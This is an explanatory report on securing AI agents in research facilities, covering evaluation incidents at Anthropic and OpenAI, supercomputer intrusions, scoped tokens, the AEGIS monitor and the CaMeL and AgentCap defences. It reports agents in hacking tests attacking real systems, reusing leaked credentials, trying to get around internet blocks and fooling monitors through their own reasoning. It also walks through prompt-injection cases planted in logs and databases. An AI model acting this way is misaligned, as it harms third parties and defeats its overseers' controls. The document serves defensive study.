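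In the four related runs, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. Claude took credentials from the real company and reached a database holding several hundred rows of production data. In another run, Claude published a harmful software package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one belonging to a security company that Claude had not been looking for.

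In the remaining run, an internal research model broke into a company's application, then stopped after concluding in its written reasoning that the company was real. But the model usually continued the attack when Anthropic later re-ran it from points in the same transcript.

The earliest of these incidents happened in April. The office of US Representative Casar noted in a letter to Anthropic that the incident had gone undetected for roughly three months, and that nothing in the company's reply suggested its own systems would ever have caught it. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed either.

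In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, among transcripts that its first search had missed. That brought the total to seven runs. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It later changed its view, finding that the models had tended to explain away signs that the internet was real and had been willing to risk harm to finish a narrow task. Researchers also tested Claude Mythos 5, the model that published the harmful package, by editing the record to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model still took offensive actions until the evidence was unambiguous. Telling an agent in a prompt where it is working is therefore a poor substitute for blocking its internet connection.

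In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately allowed internet access during a hacking test. AISI's *Incident Report* reports that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs but did not escape their sandbox.

### A defeated boundary and a missing one

OpenAI's agents got past a boundary that the company had built. At Anthropic, the boundary was only stated in the prompt and assumed by two companies because of what they believed about each other's work. An operator would need different checks to find each problem.

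Someone working inside the sandbox can find a missing boundary in a minute by requesting a public web page and seeing whether it loads. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the environments had been cut off as intended, so running this check before each test could probably have prevented them all.

OpenAI's sandboxes would have passed the same check, because a direct request from them would have failed. The company had tested and validated the sandbox. To find the weakness, testers would have had to attack the services that the sandbox could reach, and even then they might have missed flaws that nobody knew about. Because a boundary that looks sound can still fail, an operator has to put another one behind it.

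A second boundary helps most if it can't fail for the same reason as the first. Suppose a sandbox and a separate firewall each fail in one run out of 100. If the failures are independent, both fail in one run out of 10,000. If both rely on the same package service, a flaw in that service can let an agent through both, and the rate may be close to one in 100. Even one in 10,000 is optimistic, since an agent that keeps searching for flaws doesn't find them at random.

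A platform that connects laboratories is likely to have several services like OpenAI's package service, since model gateways, software registries, job queues and shared memory all have to serve more than one zone. A map of the blast radius should include these services and show what an agent could reach if it controlled one of them.

### Contractors and leftover credentials

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats Anthropic's incidents as a problem in the supply chain for evaluations, because the same partner built all the environments. This explains how the models got internet access, but not why some kept attacking after seeing signs that their targets were real.

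Scientific facilities also depend on contractors for instrument software, remote maintenance and computing. If a laboratory and its supplier each assume that the other blocks outside traffic, neither will block it. The contract should name the party that tests the connection from inside the agent's environment, and the other party should see the result. Ideally, the laboratory would also block the traffic itself, so that a supplier's mistake alone could not let an agent out.

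Credentials caused a different problem in OpenAI's case. They outlasted the runs that exposed them, so stopping the agents in those runs would not have removed them. On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the message board, where agents in later runs could use them. On 19 July, agents running on another model found key material that earlier agents had left in shared storage and used it to regain administrator access to the package service.

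After a failure, a facility should replace every credential the agent could have read, including those it apparently never used. The facility also has to search shared storage for copies and delete any accounts the agent created. OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had made. Credentials that expire within minutes would shorten this work considerably. This work is especially important for research computing centres, because intruders there have used stolen logins to move between sites.

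### What the companies are changing

OpenAI is restricting outbound traffic from its research clusters to a short list of approved destinations. High-risk workloads may have no direct or indirect internet access beyond a controlled cache for specific tasks. Separate firewalls enforce these limits, and other controls are meant to stop a workload or a compromised service from changing its own network boundary.

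OpenAI now requires high-risk code to run inside virtual machines, which imitate complete computers and separate the code from the physical machine. Network controls restrict these virtual machines at two levels, the sandbox and the wider cluster. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services, and it removed the package service from the affected research environment.

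OpenAI will regularly use its own models to attack these environments as part of its security testing. One round of tests is not enough, because staff keep changing the systems and several changes that look harmless can combine to create a security gap.

The alerting plans cover logins, networks and the systems that control the clusters, and include tripwires to catch intruders. Responders who receive the most serious alerts must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in.

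*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Anthropic had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. In April the company had begun a large security effort that included blocking outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default, but that effort left out evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. Anthropic has since moved its high-risk internal hacking tests to stronger isolation. It has also built a classifier that looks for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags a tool call, it blocks the call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

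Outside evaluators who test unreleased models with reduced safeguards now have a set of practices to follow:

- Run tests without internet access by default, and verify this before every evaluation.
- Allow one outside connection, to the model itself, and keep the keys for it outside the test environment.
- Have the model try to escape under close supervision before the real test, and confirm that the task has a solution.
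- State which targets and actions are in scope, and write limits as instructions ("you should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment.
- Monitor each run live and stop it if the agent leaves the permitted scope.

The verification rule would have caught Anthropic's own mistake, but monitoring is a less certain safeguard. When Anthropic tried its new after-the-fact monitors on the old incidents, they missed the Claude Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led them to classify the whole environment as simulated. A monitor that relies on the agent's explanation can therefore repeat the agent's error. The live blocking monitors did catch this behaviour.

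Almost everything known about these fixes comes from the companies. In August OpenAI was still developing several of its measures, and Wijk and two colleagues did not examine its planned repairs. Anthropic has agreed to an investigation by METR, the research group that employs two of those three investigators. European regulators could also open investigations of both companies as early as December, with possible fines of up to 3% of yearly sales, according to Stanciuc (2026), *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

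### Hacking tests and laboratory work

These incidents may be weak evidence about how agents would behave in laboratories. An agent that photographs samples on a tray works under very different conditions from the agents in these tests. The companies had told the models to attack computers and had removed safeguards that normally block such attacks. Some tasks may also have been impossible. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that the tendency to attack infrastructure could drop more than a hundredfold when it restored the instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT.

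The objection is right about frequency, because nobody can use the share of agents that joined the Hugging Face attack to predict how many laboratory agents would misbehave. But safeguards that cut failures a hundredfold can still leave a problem on a large platform. If they reduced the failure rate from one run in ten to one in a thousand, a platform with 10,000 runs a year would still have ten failures a year. These rates are invented, and the real ones for laboratory work are unknown.

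Some of the early warning signs appeared during ordinary tasks rather than hacking tests. On 8 May, an OpenAI agent filling in a spreadsheet during training could not open some linked files and tried to get around the internet block. Four days later, an agent that lacked a protein database file left the first note asking other agents for help. These training runs lacked the full protections of a product, so they don't show what a finished laboratory agent would do. But laboratories have similar problems every week, such as missing files and offline instruments, so an agent there needs a permitted way to report that it can't finish.

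The lesson about unverified isolation applies most directly to scientific facilities, because any agent can use a connection that someone forgot to close, even by mistake. Shared services and leftover credentials can also cause problems when agents aren't doing hacking tasks. Slow detection could matter more in a laboratory, since a facility can replace a stolen credential but may not be able to undo a physical experiment.

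The incidents provide no evidence about interlocks or one-way links, because the agents encountered neither. OpenAI's strictest remedy only partly applies to joint experiments. A hacking test can often run with no outside connection, but a joint experiment needs data from other sites. Its operators can still block all connections by default and open only the routes the experiment requires. Before each run, they could send a harmless request from inside the agent's environment to every facility the agent should be unable to reach, and cancel the run if any facility responds.

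## Research supercomputers: shared logins and the agents that inherit them

A biology laboratory and a nuclear engineering group can keep their instruments on separate networks and still run their calculations on the same supercomputer. Few research fields could pay for such a machine alone, so computing centres serve whole universities, regions or countries. Researchers from different fields use the same login servers, job queue and storage system. An agent with no direct connection between the two laboratories may be able to get from one to the other through the computing centre.

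At research supercomputing centres, file permissions stop one user from opening another's data, and some centres also separate users' running programs and network traffic. But these controls divide the machine by user, and one user often belongs to several projects. Li (2026) points out in *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* that a single account may legitimately cover the data and computing time of all those projects. Shared storage also keeps its contents between jobs, so an agent may later read a file that another user's job left in a common folder.

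Many of the same people also hold accounts at other centres. In Britain, researchers usually start on their own university's machine and work up to the regional and national ones. According to Davenport's *An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers* (2026), heavy users and their students have accounts on as many machines as they can. Davenport led the University of Bath's response when intruders exploited these overlapping accounts in May 2020.

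### Stolen logins at a dozen centres

On 11 May 2020 the University of Edinburgh took ARCHER, then Britain's national supercomputer, out of service. Its supplier, Cray, had recognised traces of an intrusion that another site had warned it about (Simpson, Whiting and colleagues, 2020, *ARCHER and ARCHER2 SP Quarterly Report*). Two days later the University of Bath concluded that intruders had compromised its machine, Balena, and took it offline too. Davenport told the university that the intruders had probably "leapfrogged" from other centres where Bath's users had accounts.

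Centres in other countries found the same thing. CSCS (2020) announced that Switzerland's national centre had shut down at short notice on 14 May and reopened by 27 May. In Germany, LRZ (2020) quoted its director as saying that someone had broken into its systems and manipulated them, and noted similar reports from Jülich and Karlsruhe. INCIBE's *European supercomputers, victims of cryptojacking* (2020) counted nearly a dozen affected machines and data centres. The European Grid Infrastructure's security team, quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, described an attacker "hopping from one victim to another using compromised SSH credentials". SSH is the standard program for logging in to a remote computer.

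The motive is less clear. Several reports described the attacks as a scheme to mine cryptocurrency. The Block's *Academic super-computers targeted by malicious crypto miners* (2020) carried a statement from a University of Edinburgh spokesman calling this incorrect for ARCHER. Davenport suspects that the mining may have been camouflage. Stolen logins explain how the intruders moved between centres, but not how they gained administrator rights at Bath. Davenport wrote in 2026 that the university community still did not know which flaw they had used.

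To recover, ARCHER's staff reset every user's password and SSH key, changed the administrators' credentials and restored the local file systems to their state before the intrusion. Afterwards users needed both a password and a key to log in. Routine account requests rose from 226 in April to 2,476 in May, mostly because everyone had to upload a new key. Isambard, a regional machine, also went offline and its users had to change their keys, although HPC-UK's *HPC RSE Meeting Notes* (2020) record no evidence that anyone had got in.

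Bath had another problem, because Balena accounts used the same passwords as the university's e-mail, teaching and other systems. Davenport limited the reset to people who had been active on Balena between 3 and 15 May. This spared the rest of the university's 25,000 users, some of whom were about to sit their first online exams. The decision was a judgement call, because there was no evidence that the intruders had collected passwords, but also no way to rule it out.

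While the machines were down, research stopped in every field that used them, no matter whose account the intruders had used. But CSCS said the Swiss weather forecasts it computes continued while outside users were locked out. A centre that can lock out outside users while keeping some internal services running can decide much more easily how to respond to an alarm.

### The light source that lost its users

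The attack on Helmholtz-Zentrum Berlin (HZB) three years later started in office computers and eventually stopped experiments. HZB runs BESSY II, a synchrotron (a ring-shaped particle accelerator) that produces intense X-rays for dozens of experimental stations. Guest researchers make about 2,700 visits to it each year.

On the night of 14 to 15 June 2023, attackers began encrypting HZB's files and servers. Andreas Klotz, the administrator on call, told HIFIS (2024), the shared IT service of Germany's Helmholtz research centres, that campus security phoned at six in the morning. At about seven, staff had the internet connection cut, which stopped the encryption from spreading because the malware lost contact with its control server. Shutting everything down then took half a day, partly because a synchrotron has to be shut down carefully.

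BESSY II produced light again on 3 July, but HZB's own stations stayed closed. The system for coordinating visitors was gone, so HZB cancelled all user measurements until December. Reconnecting every station to the network took thirteen months (HZB, *All BESSY II instruments reconnected to the network*, 2024). *Lessons Learned from the HZB security incident* (Birke, 2025) describes a complete rebuild of the network infrastructure.

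The facilities that HZB ran or hosted on separate networks did far better. Helmholtz (2023) reported that a second, smaller light source never paused. A proton accelerator kept treating patients with eye tumours, and the neutron source BER II was unaffected. Germany's national metrology institute, which has its own stations and network at BESSY II, resumed measurements as soon as the light came back.

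This is fairly good evidence for network segmentation, since all of these facilities faced the same attack on the same night. It isn't conclusive, because HZB has not said whether the attackers tried to reach the isolated systems. Segmentation also doesn't protect a facility from outages in systems it depends on. The metrology institute's network was sound, but its stations had no light for 18 days because the accelerator that supplied them was off.

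Klotz recommends strict network segmentation and multi-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. HZB adopted segmentation only after the attack, and separating old services built for an open network was slow. Klotz also regrets the loss of HZB's identity server. Without it, staff could not use their normal login for services that were still working at other Helmholtz centres. Many created accounts through Google or GitHub instead, and administrators later had to find and replace those accounts.

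### How researchers log in

An SSH key has a public half, which the user copies to every machine they want to log in to, and a private half, which they keep on their own computer. When they connect, their computer answers a challenge that requires the private half. A passphrase can protect the private half, but the user may leave it blank. The centre's administrators see only the public half, so they cannot tell whether a passphrase exists. A centre's security therefore depends partly on how carefully its users protect files on computers its administrators know nothing about.

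Many centres internally use Kerberos, an older system in which a user proves who they are once to a central server and receives an encrypted ticket. The user's programs then use the ticket to get access to each service. Tickets normally expire within a day, but until then any program running under the user's account can generally use them.

Federated identity lets people log in at one organisation with an account from another. The home institution checks the password and vouches for the person, and the other organisation decides what that person may do. Globus, a service that many laboratories use to move research data, accepts logins from more than 2,000 institutions and other providers. If a home institution loses the server that checks its logins, its people can't log in elsewhere, as happened at HZB.

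Federation can also expand what a single login can access. A researcher may link up to 20 identities to one Globus account, for example from a university and two national laboratories. Under Globus's rules, a service should check all linked identities and allow access if any of them has permission. This is convenient for people who have moved between institutions, but an agent running under the researcher's account could use one login to combine files from three institutions that had each approved access separately. A service can require a recent login with a particular identity, and probably should for sensitive data.

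### One token from issue to expiry

Both Globus and the SciTokens system use access tokens to restrict what a program can do after its user has logged in. A token is a short piece of text that a program presents with each request. Like Hardy's capabilities, it specifies what the holder may do. *SciTokens* (Withers, Brown and colleagues, 2019) follows a token through a computing job.

Suppose an astronomer wants to search recordings from a gravitational-wave detector. They submit a job from a machine at their own institution and list the recordings it needs. The job will run at a distant computing site and read data from a third site. A token server that the data's owners trust checks whether the astronomer may read the recordings. If so, it issues a refresh token, a fairly long-lived credential that can only be used to obtain other tokens. The refresh token stays on the machine at the astronomer's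 institution.

When the job starts, that machine exchanges the refresh token for an access token and sends only the access token to the distant site. The token server signs the access token, which specifies its issuer, the data it covers, what the job may do with that data, and when it expires. It can also specify which services should accept it. The job presents the token to the data server, which checks the signature, the expiry time and whether the token covers the requested file. The astronomer's password and any other credentials that would work elsewhere stay at the home site.

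Tokens of this kind can be very short-lived. A technical profile presented by WLCG (2020), the computing grid for the Large Hadron Collider, recommended a lifetime of 20 minutes and allowed at most six hours. A six-hour job would need 18 of the 20-minute tokens in turn, and the machine at home would fetch each one. Withers and colleagues also let a job have separate tokens for reading its input, running, and saving its results, so the job doesn't get permission to write until it has results to save.

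Whoever holds an access token can use it, so a job that passes its token to another program passes on everything the token allows. Globus offers a more careful method for services that need to call other services. The first service exchanges the token it received for a new one that works only at the next service and only for a limited set of actions. Each new token is still tied to the original user but can carry fewer permissions than the one before.

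Whether a revoked token stops working immediately depends on how the service checks it. A service that uses Globus normally checks each token with Globus, so tokens stop working as soon as a user withdraws consent. Globus' *Clients, Scopes, and Consents* warns that long-running work may then fail and need a restart. A service can instead check the token's signature itself, which is faster and works even when the issuer is down, but AARC, a European project on research logins, cautions that such a service will not detect a revocation.

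| Credential | What a copy of it opens | When it stops working |
|---|---|---|
| SSH key without a passphrase | The user's whole account on every machine that accepts the key | When each machine removes the public half |
| Kerberos ticket | The services at that site that the user may use | Usually within a day |
| Globus access token | One service, within the permissions the user agreed to | After 48 hours in Globus' published example, or at once if revoked |
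| Access token under the 2020 physics profile | The data and actions named in the token | After 20 minutes as recommended, six hours at most |

If someone copied both tokens a minute after they were issued, the physics token would work for another 19 minutes even if its owner noticed the theft. The Globus token would work for almost two days, but its owner could revoke it as soon as they found out. Early expiry protects better when nobody is likely to notice, which the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic suggest is common.

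Short token lifetimes also cause problems. A request to fetch data from tape can wait for days on the physics grid, and a 20-minute token would expire long before the request was processed. *Token Transition Overview* (2025) describes a move towards longer-lived tokens that each cover a single file, at least for the experiments that transfer the most data. The certificates they replace gave access to all of an experiment's storage, according to *Token based authorisation* (2025). A week-long token for one file may well be safer than a 20-minute token for all of that storage.

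Scoped tokens work at scale. By 2019, 13 users of the Open Science Grid, a network of American computing sites, had made almost two million uploads with them across 60 sites. But the tokens limit what a running job can do, and an AI agent is more likely to submit jobs than to run inside one. If the agent works under the astronomer's account, it can submit another job that asks for different data, and the token server will issue a token because the astronomer is allowed to read that data.

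### An agent with its user's whole account

Agents already do this kind of work. Aalto University in Finland has published guidance on using coding agents on its Triton cluster. Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer centre in New York, runs a service that lets researchers manage computing jobs through a chat window. *ASCEND* (2026) describes personal agents that work across several clusters and workstations for one user. *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents on MPI and Batch-Scheduled HPC* (2026) finds that the main agent frameworks give the agent its operator's access to the scheduler, the program that queues jobs and assigns them to computers.

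In Li's example, a user who belongs to projects A and B asks an agent to find out why a job in project A failed. The agent has to read the job's log to diagnose the failure, and the log contains an instruction that someone else planted. The agent opens project B's files. Its login is valid and the user is allowed to read those files, so the operating system records an ordinary event.

Li calls this a "hijacked authorized agent". If project A is about battery chemistry and project B about reactor materials, the agent has crossed from one field to another without breaching a boundary, because the centre never set one between them. The user knew the task concerned only project A, but the system had no record of that. The agent can't protect itself by ignoring the log, because it needs the evidence in it.

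Some centres and developers check jobs before they reach the scheduler. One system on Japan's Fugaku supercomputer gives the agent no command line and submits only fixed templates that have passed a trial run. This prevents many mistakes. But as *A Deterministic Security Runtime* notes, such checks end when the scheduler accepts the job, and nothing then monitors what the job does.

### Watching the agent while it works

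*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) presents AEGIS, a system meant to fill this gap. Its design assumes that an agent inherits its user's authority over every project and that some hijacking attempts will succeed. AEGIS therefore checks the agent's actions against a description of the task throughout the job.

The description is called a constraint profile. For an agent that analyses genetic data, it might allow reading from one project's folder, writing to a results folder, using four named programs, and contacting one model provider with a limited amount of data over a maximum of three hours. The profile can also allow or forbid exchanging files with other agents. Users can write the profile themselves, start from a template, or have a language model draft it from the task description. AEGIS signs the finished profile and ties it to the job number so that nobody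 can swap in a more permissive one later.

A monitoring program on each computer records when the agent opens a file, makes a network connection, sends data or starts another program. It runs partly inside the operating system's kernel, the core that handles all such requests, so the agent can't avoid it by choosing a different tool. By default, the monitoring program signs a summary and sends it to the verifier once a second.

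The verifier is a central service that compares the summaries with the profile. Because it runs elsewhere, a hijacked agent has no direct way to change the verifier's conclusions. The verifier also compares agents with each other. If one agent writes to a file and another reads it shortly afterwards, as with the shared folder in the three-facility example, the verifier raises an alert unless their profiles allow the exchange.

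AEGIS then acts through the scheduler according to how serious the violation is. It slows the job by limiting its processor time and memory for a minor violation, blocks the agent's access to shared storage for a moderate one, and pauses the job for a severe one. In critical cases, it ends the job and revokes the credentials the job used. The milder steps are useful because ending a week-long simulation over a false alarm would waste a lot of computing time, but a slowed agent can still send out a short message.

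The response also covers only the one cluster. If the user's account contained an SSH key for another centre and the agent had already used it, ending the job would not affect the second machine. Someone would have to warn that centre, and warnings between centres did not go smoothly in 2020. The warning to ARCHER went from Jülich to Cray in Germany, then to Cray in Britain, and only then to Edinburgh. At Bath, the mail system classified the response team's own messages as spam.

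### Four attacks and half a second

Li and colleagues tested AEGIS against four classes of attack on a single computer with 256 processor cores. In the first, the hostile instructions were in a file on shared storage. In the second, they were in temporary storage shared by different users' jobs running on the same computer. The third used a compromised tool, and in the fourth, several agents cooperated to move data out. In each class, the hijacked agent tried to leak data, typically through its normal encrypted connection to its model provider.

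AEGIS detected every attack in all three trials of each class. The median delay was about 0.5 seconds because the test started the attacks halfway through the one-second reporting interval. With reports every 10 seconds, the delay rose to 5 seconds. These times cover only detection, and the scheduler needs more time to act.

The agents sent out between 50 and 519 bytes before they were detected, depending on the attack. That is far less than a genome or a simulation, but it is enough for a password or an access key, and a stolen key could later give an attacker access to far more data.

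In further tests, the team replayed the four attacks in a simulated environment and switched off parts of AEGIS one at a time. Constraints and the other behavioural checks caught three of the four attacks but missed the compromised tool. With the addition of signatures, which are patterns of known malicious instructions, AEGIS caught all four. Signatures are off by default, and an attacker may be able to avoid them by changing the wording.

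A 75% detection rate means that AEGIS missed one of four attacks, and four are too few to show much about the share of real attacks that constraints would stop. Switching off any one of three other checks also reduced detection to 75%, because each check had one attack that only it could catch. A profile that listed only permitted folders caught none of the four attacks. The more useful result is probably that simple constraints are weak by themselves, and that a centre would also have to set limits on data volume, sensitive files and exchanges between agents.

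The alternatives did worse on the same four attacks. A filter for outgoing data, an audit of file access and a strict sandbox each caught two, and software that looked for unusual behaviour in one agent at a time caught none.

AEGIS raised no false alarms in six harmless workflows, but these contained only 42 actions in total. Research is often exploratory, and an agent that follows an unexpected result may need a dataset that isn't in its profile. Li raises this as an open question, along with who should enforce the limits at centres that can't modify their scheduler or file system.

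The verifier used less than 0.055% of the processor's time. The monitoring program had a larger effect in the worst case. A program that only opened files took 24% longer, and one that only read them took 28% longer, but real jobs spend most of their time on other things. In simulations with a mix of work, total overhead rose from 1.1% with 10 agents to 4.0% with 500, which many centres would accept.

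Li and colleagues acknowledge several limitations. AEGIS does not treat an action as a violation unless the profile forbids it, so people still need to review the profiles for important work. It also relies on the kernel, monitoring program and scheduler being trustworthy, and intruders with administrator rights, like those of 2020, could compromise all three. The single verifier may not cope with thousands of computers. Some results, including those for large numbers of agents, come from simulations.

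The tests covered stolen data, and other kinds of harm would be harder to detect. A hijacked or mistaken agent could write a wrong number into the correct results file using a permitted program in a permitted folder, and AEGIS would probably report no problem. A laboratory that used the number to set up its next experiment might not discover the error until later, if at all.

### What ending a job cannot undo

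Staff can often repair the damage to a computer after they stop an intruder. ARCHER's administrators restored its file systems to an earlier state and issued new keys. The machine was then as good as before, though they could not have retrieved any data the intruder had already taken.

Equipment is different because in half a second a valve can open, a robot can add liquid to the wrong sample, or an X-ray beam can damage a fragile crystal. AEGIS could detect the violation as designed and revoke every credential the agent held, but a sample that may have taken months to prepare would still be lost.

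Ending the agent's job may not stop an action it has started, because an instrument's controller could already have a list of commands and keep carrying them out. If AEGIS pauses the agent before it turns off a heater at the end of a step, the heater could stay on. At HZB, people who knew that an attack was under way still took half a day to shut everything down, partly because of the synchrotron. The equipment's own control system therefore has to be able to put the equipment in a safe state without the agent.

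Irreversible actions need a check that runs beforehand and can refuse them. AEGIS is better suited to the computing side of an experiment, where half a second of misbehaviour is usually tolerable. An agent could analyse images on the cluster under AEGIS, while its requests to move the sample or open the beam shutter went to a separate gateway at the instrument, using a credential kept off the cluster.

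## Capability tokens that authorise one agent action at a time

A gateway at an instrument needs a rule, beyond checking for a valid login, for deciding which of an agent's requests to carry out. Most agent systems combine the decision to propose an action with the decision to permit it. Several research groups have separated the two, so that the model proposes actions and a program outside the model decides whether to permit each one.

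Much of this work builds on Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025), which keeps outside text from choosing an agent's actions. AgentCap (November 2026) issues a short-lived signed permission for each action. This permission is called a capability token, and it is a version of the capabilities that Hardy proposed for his compiler.

### CaMeL: a plan that outside text cannot rewrite

Like Kim and colleagues' system, CaMeL splits the agent in two. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*). A quarantined model reads outside text but has no tools. An ordinary program called an interpreter then runs the plan and makes the tool calls.

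Suppose a researcher asks for pictures of the samples on tray 4. The privileged model writes a plan to look up the tray, have the quarantined model extract the sample positions from the technician's notes, and photograph each position. If the notes contain a hidden instruction to delete the image archive, it has no effect because the plan has no step for deleting anything and the model that wrote the plan never sees the notes.

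The hidden text can still change a value, for instance by making the quarantined model return position 9 instead of position 3. CaMeL therefore labels every value with its source and with who may read it. CaMeL's term for these labels is "capabilities", although they describe data and do not grant permission to act. Before each tool call, that tool's policy function checks the arguments and their labels, then allows or refuses the call.

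These policies apply to one call at a time, so, as Nikolaou and colleagues point out, they cannot naturally express a rule about the whole task, such as a requirement to close every incident ticket before finishing. A laboratory might want a similar rule for closing a beam shutter. Their extension, CaMeLoT, converts the plan into a map of all the orders in which its steps could run and checks such rules before any tool starts. If a plan fails, the model receives the sequence that breaks the rule and can repair the plan. The map simplifies loops, so CaMeLoT sometimes rejects a safe plan.

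### What CaMeL achieved on AgentDojo

AgentDojo has 97 ordinary tasks involving e-mail, Slack messages, banking and travel bookings. Testers hide instructions in the material that the agent reads. They then measure the share of attacked runs in which the agent does what the attacker wanted (attack success) and the share of the user's tasks that it completes (usefulness).

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) cites a completion rate of 67% for CaMeL, but later reruns were less favourable. *SecureClaw* (2026) recorded no successful attacks in 629 runs, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks when there was no attack. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) tested the banking tasks and found that CaMeL's policies halved its usefulness to 37.5%, while some attacks succeeded with the policies off. The teams used different models and adapted CaMeL's code in different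 ways, so its usefulness probably depends heavily on the setup. Its resistance to attack held up better than its usefulness in these tests.

Garby and colleagues also found errors in how CaMeL's interpreter tracks data. A value can keep its "trusted" label even when untrusted text decided which branch of the plan produced it.

CaMeL's protection of a single agent does not automatically extend to a group. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents that each ran CaMeL. One read a database of job applicants, another sent messages, and a coordinator instructed both. The user wanted a summary sent to a colleague, but the database contained a hidden order to send a copy to an outside address. The database agent and the coordinator treated the order as data and kept to their plans. The coordinator then pasted the summary, including the hidden order, into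 its instructions to the messaging agent, which trusted them and e-mailed the data to the outside address.

Their solution, multi-CaMeL, divides every message between agents into an instruction and a set of values. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains tool output, and the receiving agent's planning model cannot read the values. The team split AgentDojo's tools among specialist agents and ran 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without a defence, 0.2% when each agent ran ordinary CaMeL, and none with multi-CaMeL. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5, even without a defence. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this does not show the model is immune, because in a large public competition, attackers who adapted their methods had some success against every leading model.

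Most of the lost usefulness comes from requiring the model to write the whole plan before it sees any results. If a result shows that another step is necessary, an ordinary agent can add it, but a CaMeL agent can follow only the branches already in its plan. CaMeL therefore suits routine sample surveys much better than exploratory research, where the next measurement often depends on an unexpected result from the last one.

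### AgentCap from request to execution

AgentCap lets the model choose its next step freely and checks each step as it comes. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, describe this sequence:

1. **Request.** The model proposes a tool call with its arguments and picks a purpose from a fixed list. A wrapper around the tool server intercepts the call.
2. **Policy check.** A policy engine, which is ordinary software, checks that the agent is not in a sandbox for earlier misbehaviour, the tool is in the catalogue, and the purpose is one that the tool allows. It also checks the source of sensitive arguments, the agent's trust score, and whether the agent already holds any permissions that this one depends on. Finally, it makes sure that the new permission would not complete a forbidden combination. One failed check is enough for a refusal.
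3. **Token.** The engine signs a token that names the agent, action, resource, session and purpose, with an expiry time and a budget of calls. In the sample banking policy, a token for sending money allows one payment and lasts 30 seconds.
4. **Gateway.** A separate program verifies the signature, the expiry time, the remaining budget and the identity of the agent. It also confirms that nobody has revoked the token and that the action and resource match the call.
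5. **Execution.** The gateway forwards the call to the tool server and returns the result.

Revocation depends on the trust score, which starts at 0.8. Each refusal or abnormal result multiplies it by 0.7, so three in a row lower it to 0.56, then 0.39, then 0.27. With the default settings, the agent loses permission to change anything after the second and goes into a sandbox after the third. A normal result closes only 1% of the gap between the score and 1, so an agent needs 79 normal results to return to 0.8 after one refusal. The sample banking policy requires a score of at least 0.8 to send money, so a single honest mistake could block payments for a long time. A laboratory would want to set these numbers carefully.

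An agent can pass part of its permission to another agent in the same session. The new token must cover the same action and resource, and its budget and lifetime can't exceed the original's. Agents can exchange any messages, but messages don't grant permission. This is the rule the Department of Energy gives Genesis teams, with a program to enforce it.

The stated purpose is weak evidence, because the model generates it and a hijacked model can generate a false one. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao acknowledge this, and use the purpose field to stop a token issued for one purpose from working for another.

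*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) describes a token placed in the model's prompt as advisory and relies on a second check in the software that runs the tools. In one test, that software rejected all 452 attempts to reuse a token. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) proposes keeping the signing keys in a secure module, outside the model's context, so that the model can't leak them.

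### Five images in one hour

Suppose a facility lets an agent acquire five images on one microscope within an hour. The policy engine could issue this token:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Token number | 5017 |
| Agent | Imaging agent |
| Action | Acquire image |
| Resource | Microscope 1 |
| Session | Tray 4 survey |
| Purpose | Compare sample surfaces |
| Issued | 10:00 |
| Expires | 11:00 |
| Budget | 5 images |

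AgentCap's tokens also contain the trust score, the required and forbidden permissions, and a reference to the audit record. The signature covers all the fields, so the agent can't change any of them without invalidating the token.

| Time | Requested call | Gateway's decision | Images left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:05 | One image on microscope 1 | Allowed | 4 |
| 10:10 | One image on microscope 2 | Refused: wrong instrument | 4 |
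| 10:15 to 10:35 | Four images on microscope 1 | Allowed | 0 |
| 10:40 | One image on microscope 1 | Refused: budget spent | 0 |
| 11:02 the next day | One image on microscope 1, with a new token issued at 10:00 and used twice | Refused: expired | 3 |

If someone hijacks the agent at 10:06, they can take four more pictures of whatever is under microscope 1.

A budget limits an agent only if the issuer also limits new tokens. After the refusal at 10:40, the agent might ask for another token, and none of AgentCap's seven checks counts the tokens the engine has already issued for the same approval. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) shows that even single-use tokens do not prevent this, because an agent that retries, replans or restarts after a crash can get a new token for an action it has already carried out. The issuer has to keep a lasting record of the user's approval and how much of it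 remains.

Lost replies cause a similar problem. If the camera fires but the connection drops, the agent may ask for the same image again. A second exposure hardly matters for a robust metal sample, but it would destroy some crystals. To prevent this, the system must reserve the image in its record before sending the request, and the microscope's software must recognise a repeated request.

### The right tool with the wrong argument

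A token that authorises an agent to send money doesn't stop the agent from sending it to an attacker. In Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's example, a user asks the agent to pay a bill, and a line injected into a transaction record names the attacker as the recipient. The agent's tool, purpose and budget are correct, but the recipient is wrong.

AgentCap's policy therefore marks the recipient as a sensitive argument and lists the trusted sources. During the task, the engine records the values that came from each source. It blocks the payment if the recipient's name appeared only in untrusted text. If the user's request also contains the name, the payment can go ahead.

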